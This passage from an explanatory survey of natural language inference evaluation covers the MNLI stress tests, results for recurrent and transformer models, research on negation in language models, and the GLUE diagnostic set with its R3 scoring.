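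The result was 7,596 pairs. In a sample of 100, at least two of three annotators agreed with 91% of the labels, found 92% of the pairs grammatical and considered the arithmetic trivial in 98%. But the rules used to build the pairs are so regular that other researchers later solved most of the test with three surface rules and no arithmetic.

The distraction tests use every pair in the MNLI development data and add a statement that is always true:

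| Test | Added words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" | end of the hypothesis |
| Negation | "and false is not true" | end of the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true", five times | end of the premise |

For the spelling test, a program picked one word at random in each hypothesis and either swapped two neighboring letters, as in "teh" for "the", or replaced a letter with one next to it on an English keyboard.

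### Why an added tautology keeps the label

A statement that is true in every possible situation is a tautology. Call the premise *p*, the hypothesis *h* and the tautology *T*. Since *T* is never false, "*h* and *T*" is true in exactly the situations where *h* is true. Each of the three labels describes how the situations where *p* is true relate to those where *h* is true, so each survives the addition:

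- Entailment means that *h* is true wherever *p* is true. *T* is true there as well, so "*h* and *T*" is too.
- Contradiction means that *h* is false wherever *p* is true. A conjunction with a false part is false, so "*h* and *T*" is also false in all those situations.
- Neutral means that *h* is true in some situations where *p* is true and false in others. Adding *T* changes none of them, so the hypothesis remains open.

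The same reasoning covers the length test, because "*p* and *T*" is true in exactly the same situations as *p*.

The logic is sound, but MNLI's labels record what a sensible reader would conclude, and readers expect words to be there for a reason. Someone who reads that a country's history "has been turbulent and false is not true" may look for a point in the second half, or decide that the premise doesn't support it. Naik and colleagues recognized this risk and had three annotators label pairs from the distraction sets. Their labels agreed with the intended ones 91% of the time for word overlap and 85% for length mismatch, close to the 88.7% agreement in MNLI itself. Only two of 100 sampled pairs were ungrammatical, neither because of the added words.

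Naik and colleagues give no agreement figure for the negation set, although human accuracy is most in doubt there because "false is not true" takes more effort to read than "true is true".

### Results for the first six models

Naik and colleagues tested six models trained on MNLI, all of which compress each sentence into a single vector. Four were Nie and Bansal's encoder, InferSent, the competition's overall winner (which combines several networks and uses gated attention to weight words), and a smaller entry called RiverCorners. The other two were baselines, a plain recurrent network that processes each sentence in both directions (BiLSTM) and a model that adds up word embeddings and ignores word order (CBOW). The table gives percent accuracy on the matched data, except for the numerical test, which isn't split into matched and mismatched halves. Mismatched results on the other tests were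 similar.

| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's encoder | 74.2 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7 | 11.6 | 30.3 | 58.3 | 52.4 | 63.7 | 68.3 |
| RiverCorners | 71.3 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 53.7 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| InferSent | 70.3 | 14.4 | 28.8 | 50.0 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
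| BiLSTM | 70.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 51.4 | 49.7 | 65.0 |
| CBOW | 63.5 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 53.6 | 43.7 | 48.0 | 60.3 |

Every model lost accuracy on every test. Nie and Bansal's encoder had the highest MNLI score but the lowest scores on numbers, word overlap, negation and spelling. This is probably partly because the tests reproduce errors that this model had made. The tests are therefore better for showing that all six models have weaknesses than for ranking them.

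Scores on the antonym test ranged from 3.6%, for CBOW on the mismatched data, to 36.4%. Guessing would score about 33%, and always answering "contradiction" would score 100%. As on Breaking NLI, the models mostly answered "entailment" for two nearly identical sentences. That answer accounted for 86% of the errors on the matched data, averaged over the four non-baseline models. Baseline models scored higher, averaging 67%, on the ordinary MNLI pairs that annotators had tagged as containing antonyms. Naik and colleagues suggest that other cues in those pairs reveal the label.

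They also compared RiverCorners, the best of the four on antonyms, with the gated-attention encoder, the worst. Of the antonym pairs that both handled correctly, 89.8% occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of those that both got wrong. Glockner and colleagues found a similar pattern for ESIM. Seeing a pair in training contradictions evidently helped, but it wasn't enough, since more than half of the pairs both got wrong had also appeared there.

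The type of antonym also mattered. In a sample of 100 shared successes, 99 involved complementary antonyms, where one word applies exactly when the other doesn't, such as "alive" and "dead". In a sample of 100 shared failures, 20 involved relational antonyms, such as "parent" and "child", and 7 involved opposites on a scale, such as "hot" and "cold".

On the numerical test, no model beat chance. Nie and Bansal's encoder and the BiLSTM shared 4,337 errors, and in 78% of these the models wrongly answered "entailment". Most of the remaining errors were entailed pairs containing "more than" or "less than", which the models labeled contradictions. Crowdworkers often used these phrases when writing contradictions for MNLI. A model that makes both kinds of error can get all three labels wrong, which would explain why Nie and Bansal's encoder scored 21%, well below chance.

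Misspellings lowered the scores of four models by only three to five points. InferSent lost 12 points and Nie and Bansal's encoder lost 23. Both depend on whole-word embeddings, so they treat a misspelled word as an unknown word. RiverCorners and the BiLSTM do too, but they average over all the words in a sentence, which may dilute the effect of one misspelled word. The spelling column matches the results for swapped letters in nouns and adjectives. When the program could misspell any word, the score of Nie and Bansal's encoder fell further, to 43.0%.

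### What the negation and word-overlap tests measure

Accuracy fell by about 23 points on the negation test, averaged over the six models. The models answered "neutral" more often when the correct label was something else. If they had learned to associate "not" with contradiction, they should have mislabeled more entailed and neutral pairs as contradictions, but Naik and colleagues found no increase in these errors over the original development data.

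The word-overlap test helps to explain this, because it adds a similar phrase without a negation. Scores on it fell by about 17 points on average, so roughly three quarters of the drop on the negation test occurs even without "not" or "false" in the added words. That leaves only about six points for the negation itself, though the comparison is imperfect because the negation phrase is also one word longer. Naik and colleagues likewise conclude that the extra words probably affected the models more than the "not" did.

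In the training data, neutral hypotheses are often longer and contain words missing from the premise. Adding "and true is true" makes a hypothesis longer and introduces such words, so a shift toward "neutral" is consistent with these artifacts. False "neutral" answers made up 33% to 39% of each model's errors on the ordinary development data. On the word-overlap test, they made up 74% to 86% of errors for five of the models and 43% for Nie and Bansal's encoder.

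The name of the word-overlap test is misleading, because the test lowers overlap. One example pairs the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" with the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent". Four of the hypothesis's six words occur in the premise, if "country's" counts as "country". The test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which reduces the overlap to four words of ten. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, correctly describe the test as an attempt to reduce overlap so that a model stops answering "entailment". But *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which introduced a dataset that people wrote to defeat models, lists "high word overlap" among the features of the stress tests.

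A low score on the word overlap test suggests that a model needs shared words to recognize entailment. The test doesn't create pairs with high overlap and a label other than entailment, so a high score does not show that the model avoids the opposite mistake of inferring entailment from shared words. The antonym and numerical tests do create such pairs, though for other purposes, and HANS was designed around them.

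Naik and colleagues' explanation fits the length test less well. They attribute the test's effect to lower similarity between the sentences, but the lengthened premise keeps every word it shared with the hypothesis, and the models still lost between 10 and 26 points. All six had to encode the premise and twenty irrelevant words in one vector, so a less precise representation of the premise is at least as plausible a cause.

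Similarly, a model can pass the negation test by ignoring everything after "and", without knowing what "not" means. The test also uses a single fixed phrase, and a model that Naik and colleagues trained on that phrase still failed on a different tautology. Zhou and Bansal looked for the link between negation and contradiction in more natural text. They selected ordinary MNLI pairs so that words typical of contradictions no longer predicted the label.

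### Transformers on the same tests

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated the experiment with the large versions of BERT and two successors, XLNet and RoBERTa. These are their matched results, in percent:

| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Word overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
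| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 64.6 | 56.8 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |

The gains on antonyms and numbers are large. The length test no longer had much effect, lowering scores by only two or three points. This fits the idea that the older models had trouble because they compressed a long premise into one vector, whereas a transformer can compare individual words across the two sentences.

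The negation results of Aspillaga and colleagues don't support their conclusion that transformers are more robust than recurrent networks. The three transformers lost 29 to 31 points of accuracy, while the older models lost an average of 23. Models that start with higher accuracy have more to lose, but each transformer also lost a larger share of its original accuracy, about a third, compared with 27% for the plain BiLSTM.

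The three models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. On the negation test, Aspillaga and colleagues report that entailed pairs labeled neutral made up 93% of BERT's errors and 91% of XLNet's, while 85% of RoBERTa's errors were neutral pairs labeled entailment. The test was meant to provoke models into answering "contradiction" on seeing "not", but this was not the main error for any of the three. RoBERTa's errors are also the opposite of what lower overlap should cause. Accuracies on the numerical test were similar, but XLNet got 90% of the entailed pairs right and RoBERTa got 89% of the neutral ones right, and neither reached 74% on its other two labels.

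A further experiment counts against reduced word overlap as the explanation for transformers' loss of accuracy. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20 points, but accuracy rose with each further copy and was nearly back to normal with five. The other models behaved similarly. If reduced overlap were the cause, five copies should have lowered accuracy the most. Perhaps the models treat one copy as part of the hypothesis's content but five as filler.

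In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each test, they reported the best score among models with at least 85% accuracy on their own test data. On the matched data, these scores were about 89% for antonyms, 90% for length, 90% for spelling, 83% for word overlap and 77% for negation. The antonym and length scores exceed the rates at which people agreed with the labels (86% and 85%), so further gains on those sets would mean little. The negation score has room to improve, but how much is unknown because there is no human agreement rate for that test.

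### Negation in large language models

In the negation stress test, the added "not" should not change the answer. Most later research on negation uses tasks where negation should change the answer, so those results aren't direct updates of the 2018 scores.

Some of these tasks are still natural language inference, such as MoNLI, where negation reverses the direction of entailment. Holding a dog entails holding an animal, but *not* holding an animal entails *not* holding a dog. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that GPT-neo language models did poorly on most inference benchmarks of this kind when given only instructions. Larger versions did little better, and the largest often did worse.

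*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) reports that BERT and RoBERTa exceed 99% on several parts of two such benchmarks after fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own examples. This shows that the models can learn the pattern in those examples, but they may still fail on negation in other forms. The scores were also too high to compare methods, so Tan and Blanco trained the models on SNLI instead.

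Tan and Blanco studied other forms of negation, including prefixes and suffixes ("uncomfortable", "careless") and phrases such as "no longer". They gave models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article would contain a negation. On CondaQA, a question-answering benchmark about negation, BERT's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the training examples used prefixes and suffixes, and to 48.3% when they used single words such as "not". The gains are small, but they suggest that a test built around "not" alone covers a narrow part of negation.

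Models also mishandle negation in open-ended questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks, producing 105,048 pairs. "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city is a good answer. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. The rate ranged from 37% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters to 71% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. For the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, it was 52% and 40%.

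Size helped within the Gemma family, where the rate fell from 61% for the smallest model to 37% for the largest. Models were also more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident about, though one would expect the opposite if they used their knowledge of the right answer to rule it out.

These rates call for some caution because people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, and a helpful reader might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid" anyway. The eight models also don't include the strongest ones now available. Still, ignoring "not" is nearly the reverse of the failure in the stress test, where models changed their answers because of words they should have ignored.

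Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, studied a third task, completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the probabilities that six open models gave to a correct and an incorrect word. Without the negation, the models gave the correct word the higher probability 92% to 97% of the time. With it, they did so only 45% to 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Inserting "not" moved the probabilities in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough to make the correct word more likely than the incorrect one.

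Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between words. Heads in the middle layers build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" makes "solid" more likely. Certain later heads, which the researchers call shortcut heads, counteract this by promoting words associated with the phrase itself, which leads to completions like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". When the researchers blocked later-layer attention from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. In one model whose developers had published intermediate versions, this accuracy fell sharply early in pre-training and then partly recovered, which suggests that the shortcut forms early.

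Negation seems to be easier for models to handle in translation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that multilingual models translate negation robustly. In six open models, adding or removing a single internal feature controlled whether a translation was negated, in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. A model can translate the "not" without finding an alternative to what the sentence denies.

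Yoon and colleagues trace the weakness to that search for an alternative. In the models whose internals they examined, negation weakened the retrieval of the original answer and promoted a default answer from the same category, such as Paris for capitals. The model repeats its original answer if that answer is too strong to suppress or is also the default. On this account, negation can fail even without a competing shortcut, because the correction is too weak. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to make larger corrections when it was more confident of the original answer. The share of negated questions on which it changed its answer rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five.

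## The GLUE diagnostic set: entailment sorted by linguistic phenomenon

The GLUE diagnostic set covers 33 linguistic phenomena in about 1,100 examples. It is much broader and much smaller than Breaking NLI, which tests one kind of inference, and the stress tests, which cover six suspected causes of error. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) published it in *GLUE* as part of the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a benchmark that ranks systems by their average score on nine existing English datasets, including MNLI. Anyone who submitted a system to the GLUE leaderboard also had to run its MNLI classifier on the diagnostic examples. The results appeared beside the main scores but did not count toward the average.

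### From FraCaS to GLUE

Linguists sorted inference problems by phenomenon long before neural networks were applied to the task. Robin Cooper and other members of a research consortium published the FraCaS suite ("Framework for Computational Semantics") in 1996. It has 346 problems, each with one to five premises, a question, and an answer of "yes", "no" or "don't know", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, given the premise "Mary used her workstation", the answer to "Does Mary have a workstation?" is "yes". The largest groups of problems deal with quantifiers such as "every" and "most" (80 problems), time (75) and ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader can fill in (55).

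AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025), who surveyed diagnostic datasets in several languages, note that the FraCaS project never tested a system on its problems. They wrongly credit the suite to Stanford, where Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning later made the problems machine-readable and turned the questions into statements.

Wang and colleagues based their list of phenomena roughly on FraCaS, and also took inspiration from a 2017 contest in which people tried to break language systems. The FraCaS problems are minimal and uniform because they were meant to test linguistic theories. For GLUE, the researchers wanted variety, so they started from sentences in news stories, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers. Not every sentence came from such texts, though. AL Jallad and colleagues reproduce five pairs built around "Everyone has a set of principles to live by", and the dataset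 lists their source as "Artificial".

To build an example, the researchers looked for a sentence that could easily be made to show a chosen phenomenon and edited it in two ways to get a pair. They kept the edits small, so that the two sentences shared most of their words and structure and offered few surface cues. They then labeled the pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise. When possible, they made several pairs with different labels from one source sentence. Hugging Face's *GLUE* dataset page lists 1,104 examples. About 42% are entailments, 35% are neutral and 23% are contradictions.

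Because each pair is labeled in both directions, a model has to distinguish the premise from the hypothesis. Sympathy for everyone affected by an accident implies sympathy for any one victim, but not the reverse. A model that only measures how similar two sentences are will give both examples the same label and get at least one wrong. Contradictions don't test this distinction, because if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first.

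The set also has its own rule about when two sentences describe the same event. AL Jallad and colleagues quote the guidelines, which assume that two noun phrases with the same description refer to the same thing, but that two verbs describe the same event only if their main participants match. Under this rule, "John gave Gary a dollar reluctantly" contradicts a sentence in which he gave it enthusiastically. But "Gary gave John a dollar" can be true alongside "John gave Gary a dollar", unless the sentences otherwise show that there was only one gift. Under SNLI's rules, both pairs would be contradictions. Readers may disagree with some of these judgments, according to the GLUE guidelines, but anyone who wants to avoid the problem can merge contradiction and neutral into one label, because these disputes are almost always between those two.

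### The four categories

Wang and colleagues grouped the 33 phenomena into four categories. The counts below add up to more than 1,104 because many examples belong to more than one category.

| Category | Examples | Entailment (%) | Neutral (%) | Contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics | 368 | 41.8 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| Predicate-argument structure | 424 | 49.3 | 37.0 | 13.7 |
| Logic | 364 | 35.4 | 37.6 | 26.9 |
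| Knowledge | 284 | 41.9 | 26.4 | 31.7 |

Lexical semantics covers inferences that depend on the meanings of words. Some resemble those in Breaking NLI, such as the step from "dog" to "animal" or the conflict between "affordable" and "unaffordable". Others concern factivity, or whether a sentence commits the speaker to a claim inside it. "I recognize that X" entails X, as does "I did not recognize that X", but "I believe that X" does not. Similarly, someone who barely finished a task did finish it, while someone who almost finished did not. The category also includes symmetric relations. If John married Gary, then Gary married John, but John can like Gary without Gary liking him back.

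Predicate-argument structure concerns how the parts of a sentence fit together, including who did what to whom. "Jake broke the vase" entails "the vase broke" but not "Jake broke", and "I baked him a cake" does not entail "I baked him". Some examples depend on how an adjective combines with a noun. An old surgeon who plays the violin is an old violinist, but a skilled surgeon who plays the violin is not necessarily a skilled violinist. Others require the reader to fill in missing words. In one premise, many members of Russia's ruling system "can imagine no other leader". Adding "than Putin" produces an entailed hypothesis, while "than themselves" produces a contradiction.

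The logic category includes negation, "and", "or", "if", quantifiers, numbers and the order of events. In textbook logic, a conditional doesn't by itself entail its second half, so "If both apply, they are essentially impossible" does not entail that they are impossible. English doesn't always follow such rules. "If you think about it, it's the perfect reverse psychology tactic" does entail that the tactic is perfect, because readers don't take that to depend on whether you think about it.

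The knowledge category contains examples that also require facts or common sense. For example, if there are good hikes around Mt. Fuji, there are good hikes in Japan, and if a man sees his barber every week, he gets his hair cut every week. FraCaS deliberately excluded such inferences. Wang and colleagues point out that all language understanding takes some background knowledge, so this category includes only the examples where it matters most.

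### Upward and downward monotone contexts

Several of the logic examples involve monotonicity, which determines whether a sentence stays true when a phrase in it becomes more general or more specific. "Pet" is more general than "pet squirrel", and "happy pet squirrel" is more specific. (The GLUE paper's appendix describes this chain of word meanings the wrong way round, but its example sentences are correct.) The effect of exchanging these phrases depends on the word in front of them:

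| Premise | Does it still follow with "pet"? | Does it still follow with "happy pet squirrel"? |
|---|---|---|
| I have a pet squirrel | Yes | No |
| I have no pet squirrels | No | Yes |
| I have exactly one pet squirrel | No | No |

The position after "a" is upward monotone, which means that replacing the phrase there with a more general one gives a sentence that follows from the original. The position after "no" is downward monotone, so the replacement must be more specific instead. The position after "exactly one" is neither. "I have exactly one pet squirrel" doesn't entail "I have exactly one pet", because the speaker may also have a dog, and it doesn't entail "I have exactly one happy pet squirrel", because the squirrel may be miserable.

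One pair in the diagnostic set uses "not" to create a downward monotone context. In the first sentence, the timing of a meeting "has not been set", and in the second it "has not been considered". People who set a time have normally considered it, so "set" is the more specific word, and without "not" the first sentence would entail the second. The "not" reverses the entailment. If nobody has considered the timing, nobody has set it, but people may have considered it without setting it. The correct label is therefore "neutral" when the first sentence is the premise and "entailment" when the second is.

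A system with correct data on every word relation can still get this pair wrong. The WordNet baseline that Glockner and colleagues built for Breaking NLI predicts "entailment" whenever the replacement word is more general. That rule works only in upward monotone contexts, so it would give the wrong answer here in both directions.

### Scoring with R3

Accuracy would be misleading on this set because its labels are unevenly distributed, so Wang and colleagues used R3, a correlation between the predicted and true labels. Jan Gorodkin proposed the general version for any number of categories in *Comparing two K-category assignments by a K-category correlation coefficient* (2004), a paper on predicting RNA structure. Biologists already used a two-category measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, but with it they had to discard information whenever a prediction could also be "unknown".

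Let *s* be the number of examples and *c* the number that the model labels correctly. For each label *k*, let *t*ₖ be the number of examples that truly have it and *p*ₖ the number to which the model gives it. Then

R3 = (*cs* − Σ *p*ₖ*t*ₖ) / √[(*s*² − Σ *p*ₖ²)(*s*² − Σ *t*ₖ²)]

Suppose 100 examples consist of 42 entailments, 35 neutral pairs and 23 contradictions, the same proportions as in the diagnostic set. A model answers "entailment" 70 times, "neutral" 20 times and "contradiction" 10 times, and gets 50 right.

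1. The sum of *p*ₖ*t*ₖ is 70 × 42 + 20 × 35 + 10 × 23 = 3,870.
2. The numerator is 50 × 100 − 3,870 = 1,130.
3. The first bracket is 10,000 − (4,900 + 400 + 100) = 4,600.
4. The second bracket is 10,000 − (1,764 + 1,225 + 529) = 6,482.
5. The square root of 4,600 × 6,482 is about 5,460, so R3 is 1,130 / 5,460, or about 0.21.

Dividing the sum in the first step by 100 gives 38.7, the number of correct answers we would expect if the model's 100 answers were shuffled at random among the examples. The model got 50 right, only 11.3 more than chance. The denominator scales this difference so that a perfect model scores 1.

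A program that always answered "entailment" would be right 42% of the time. Shuffling its answers would change nothing, so the numerator is 4,200 − 4,200 = 0. The first bracket is also zero, so the fraction is undefined and the score is 0 by convention. A constant answer can still score highly on accuracy, as it did on Breaking NLI.

A negative score means that a model did worse than a random shuffle of its own answers would have. This can happen when the model has learned a real relation between sentences but applies it backwards.

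### Checks on artifacts and human performance

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the labels could be predicted from the hypotheses alone. They trained two classifiers of the kind Gururangan and colleagues had used, one on SNLI hypotheses and one on MNLI hypotheses, and ran both on the diagnostic set. The SNLI classifier got 32.7% of the labels right and the MNLI classifier got 36.4%, close to the third expected from guessing. Such classifiers had done far better on SNLI's and MNLI's own test data.

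Wang and colleagues conclude that the set doesn't suffer from such artifacts. Their check covers only cues that a model could learn from SNLI or MNLI, and the diagnostic set might have others of its own. But the set is not meant for training, so a model would have no opportunity to learn those cues from it.

Six language-processing researchers each labeled 100 examples to estimate human performance. The examples were 50 randomly chosen sentence pairs, each presented in both directions. The researchers' average R3 was 0.80, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.73, similar to the agreement on ordinary inference data. For someone who uses the three labels in the right proportions, an R3 of 0.80 corresponds to about 87% accuracy. However, the annotators were specialists and labeled less than a tenth of the set.

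### What the first models got wrong

The first models did far worse. The best of the 17 that Wang and colleagues tested scored 0.28, equivalent to about 53% accuracy under the same assumption, although it had reached 77% on MNLI. It was a BiLSTM, the two-directional recurrent network that Naik and colleagues used as a baseline, with attention and ELMo added. Attention lets the model compare each word of one sentence with each word of the other. ELMo provides word vectors that vary with context, taken from language models trained on about a billion words.

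The table gives R3 for some of the models. The BiLSTMs were trained only on MNLI, while InferSent and GenSen are pretrained sentence encoders.

| Model | All examples | Universal quantifiers | Double negation | Restrictivity | Downward monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| InferSent | 0.18 | 0.77 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| GenSen | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
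| BiLSTM | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| BiLSTM with ELMo | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.42 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| BiLSTM with attention and ELMo | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.42 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Universal quantifiers, such as "all" and "everyone", seem easy for models in this set. Wang and colleagues concluded from reading the examples that a model could often find the label from cue words like "all". In the pairs about principles to live by, for example, when one sentence begins with "Everyone" and the other with "No one", the label is "contradiction" in both directions, and a model can learn this without learning what either quantifier means. The cue can't be as simple as the presence of one word, since the model that averages word vectors receives the same words and scored only 0.03. Averaging may have diluted the cue too much for it to be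 useful.

Double negation is harder because the model has to combine two negative elements, which may look quite different. "The market is not impossible to navigate" means that it is possible to navigate, so a model that treats "not" or "impossible" as a sign of contradiction will get the pair wrong. ELMo raised the BiLSTM's score on these examples from 0.04 to 0.42, but the version with ELMo scored only 0.02 when Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model on all nine GLUE tasks together.

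Restrictivity concerns whether a modifier picks out some members of a group or only comments on all of them. "I finished all of my homework due today" doesn't entail "I finished all of my homework", because "due today" narrows down the homework. "I got rid of all those pesky bedbugs" does entail "I got rid of all those bedbugs", because "pesky" only expresses annoyance. In both pairs, the hypothesis is the premise with a modifier deleted, so a model that treats deletion as a sign of entailment gets the homework pair wrong. It is also likely to get the reversed homework pair wrong, because "I finished all of my homework" entails "I finished all of my homework due today" even though the hypothesis adds words.

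The phrase after "all" is a downward monotone context, so the homework pair involves the same difficulty as the meeting pair. Wang and colleagues examined the errors on downward monotone examples and found that the models detected when a word became more general or when words disappeared. The models treated either change as a sign of entailment, as if the context were upward monotone, and so predicted entailment in the wrong direction. This rule works for most sentences without a negation, and the researchers connected it to the subsequence heuristic, one of the shortcuts that HANS was later built to test.

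The GLUE paper also suggests that attention makes this mistake more likely. Its results offer little support for that, because the BiLSTM's score fell from 0.12 to −0.03 with attention and by the same amount with ELMo but no attention.

The scores for single phenomena probably rest on few examples, so a few different answers could change them considerably. On restrictivity, eight of the 17 models scored exactly −0.15 and three scored exactly −0.26, which would be a strange coincidence in a large sample. Still, 14 of the 17 scored below zero, and models that were guessing should land above zero about as often as below it. The models are not independent, though, because most of them learned from MNLI and may have picked up the same shortcut there.

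### Comparing models, not categories

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing different models on the same category, and advise against comparing one model's scores across categories, because the examples don't represent any natural population of sentences. They chose each example by hand, so a category's difficulty depends partly on which sentences they picked. An R3 of 0.70 on universal quantifiers and −0.15 on restrictivity doesn't prove that quantifiers are the easier part of English. If other writers had produced quantifier pairs without helpful cue words, the ranking could have been different.

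Overlapping tags also make the category scores harder to interpret. The pair about the meeting is tagged as both lexical entailment and downward monotone. A model could fail it by mishandling either the relation between "set" and "considered" or the way "not" reverses the entailment, and either error lowers its score in both categories. The researchers also left many pairs that involve monotonicity without a tag for it, because almost any substitution of one phrase for another involves it and tagging them all would have made the category too broad to be useful.

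For the same reasons, the GLUE paper says the overall score is not expected to predict how well a system would work in practice. It offers the set as a tool for studying errors, comparing models qualitatively, and developing harder examples. The stress tests, with thousands of examples for each phenomenon, give more precise scores, but most of them vary a single template. In the diagnostic set, by contrast, a careful reader can learn a lot from individual examples but not much from small differences in scores.

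### SuperGLUE and later scores

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by early July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4 on GLUE's nine tasks, above the human estimate of 87.1. On the diagnostic set, however, the best R3 was 0.42, about half the human figure. Models had improved on some categories, including double negation, but restrictivity remained hard, and the best models still scored around or below chance on "or" and on downward monotone contexts.

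Most of the GLUE team also worked on its more difficult successor, SuperGLUE, and kept the diagnostic set because leading models still did badly on it. SuperGLUE does not include MNLI, so the predictions had to come from a model fine-tuned on RTE, a collection of about 2,500 training examples from the older textual entailment competitions. RTE has only two labels, so the researchers merged contradiction and neutral into "not entailment". The GLUE guidelines had proposed the same merger to settle disputes over whether two sentences describe the same event, but the SuperGLUE team made it for practical reasons. With two labels, R3 is the same as the Matthews correlation coefficient.

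| System | Two-label score |
|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 0.00 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.00 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on RTE | 0.23 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI and then RTE | 0.38 |
| Human estimate | 0.77 |

The estimate of human performance comes from crowdworkers who had completed a short training phase. They got 88% of the labels right, so the task does not require a linguist.

The two BERT entries started from the same pre-trained model, but one scored much higher because it was also fine-tuned on MNLI, which is far larger than RTE. A diagnostic score reflects a model's inference training data as well as what it learned in pre-training. Comparing the 0.38 with the 0.42 from GLUE is therefore unsafe, since both the labels and the training data had changed.

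By early 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model had passed the human average on SuperGLUE, scoring 90.3 against 89.8, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Microsoft later announced that another of its models, T-NLRv5, had matched people on MNLI and RTE, the last two GLUE tasks on which people were still ahead. Scores on the diagnostic set have very likely risen too, because systems answer it with models fine-tuned on those two datasets. But neither result shows by how much, because the diagnostic set doesn't count toward either benchmark's average. In 2019, a system had already beaten the human average on GLUE while scoring about half as well as people on the diagnostic examples.

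The leaderboards are little help in judging current models. CodeSOTA's *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a history of the two benchmarks, reports that SuperGLUE averages leveled off at about 91 in 2022 and that few systems have appeared since. The developers of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini have not submitted those models. The figures of 0.28, 0.42 and 0.38 therefore describe models from 2018 and 2019 and shouldn't be taken as estimates for current ones.

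### The case for standard categories

Researchers have since built similar sets for other languages. ALUE, an Arabic benchmark from 2021, has 1,147 diagnostic pairs in categories close to GLUE's. In one translated example, "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". CLUE, a Chinese benchmark, sorts its examples into nine categories without subdividing them. XTREME, which covers 40 languages, used machine translation for some of its test data, and its developers warned that the translated data was too noisy to treat as correct.

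AL Jallad and colleagues compared the categories in these sets and found no agreement on what to call them or which ones to include. Adjectives are a main category in FraCaS but fall under predicate-argument structure in GLUE. Quantifiers are also a main category in FraCaS, but GLUE divides them between lexical semantics and logic, and ALUE separates "all" and "some" from logic. Monotonicity is one of nine main categories in CLUE but a subdivision of logic in GLUE. Researchers therefore have no matching scores to compare if they want to know whether a model handles quantifiers equally well in English and Chinese.

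They ask why the field has nothing like the ISO standards used in industry, and propose that linguists supervise the creation of one shared hierarchy of phenomena. Their own survey illustrates the need. Its table of counts lists 50 Chinese examples under ellipsis and 54 under verbs, though neither is in its list of CLUE's nine categories. It also calls upward monotone inference inductive reasoning, but inferring "I have a pet" from "I have a cat" is as deductive as any downward monotone inference, because the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true.

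A common set of names would make results easier to find and show which phenomena a test leaves out. Agreeing on the hierarchy itself would be harder. Wang and colleagues say that their categories don't follow any particular linguistic theory and that there is room to argue about where an example belongs. Standard names also wouldn't make scores from different sets comparable. Two sets could both have a "double negation" category but differ in vocabulary, sentence length and the proportion of each label, so a model might score higher on one because its examples are easier. Comparing difficulty across languages would require matched examples as well as matching names.

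## Smaller sets for word order, quantifiers and word swaps

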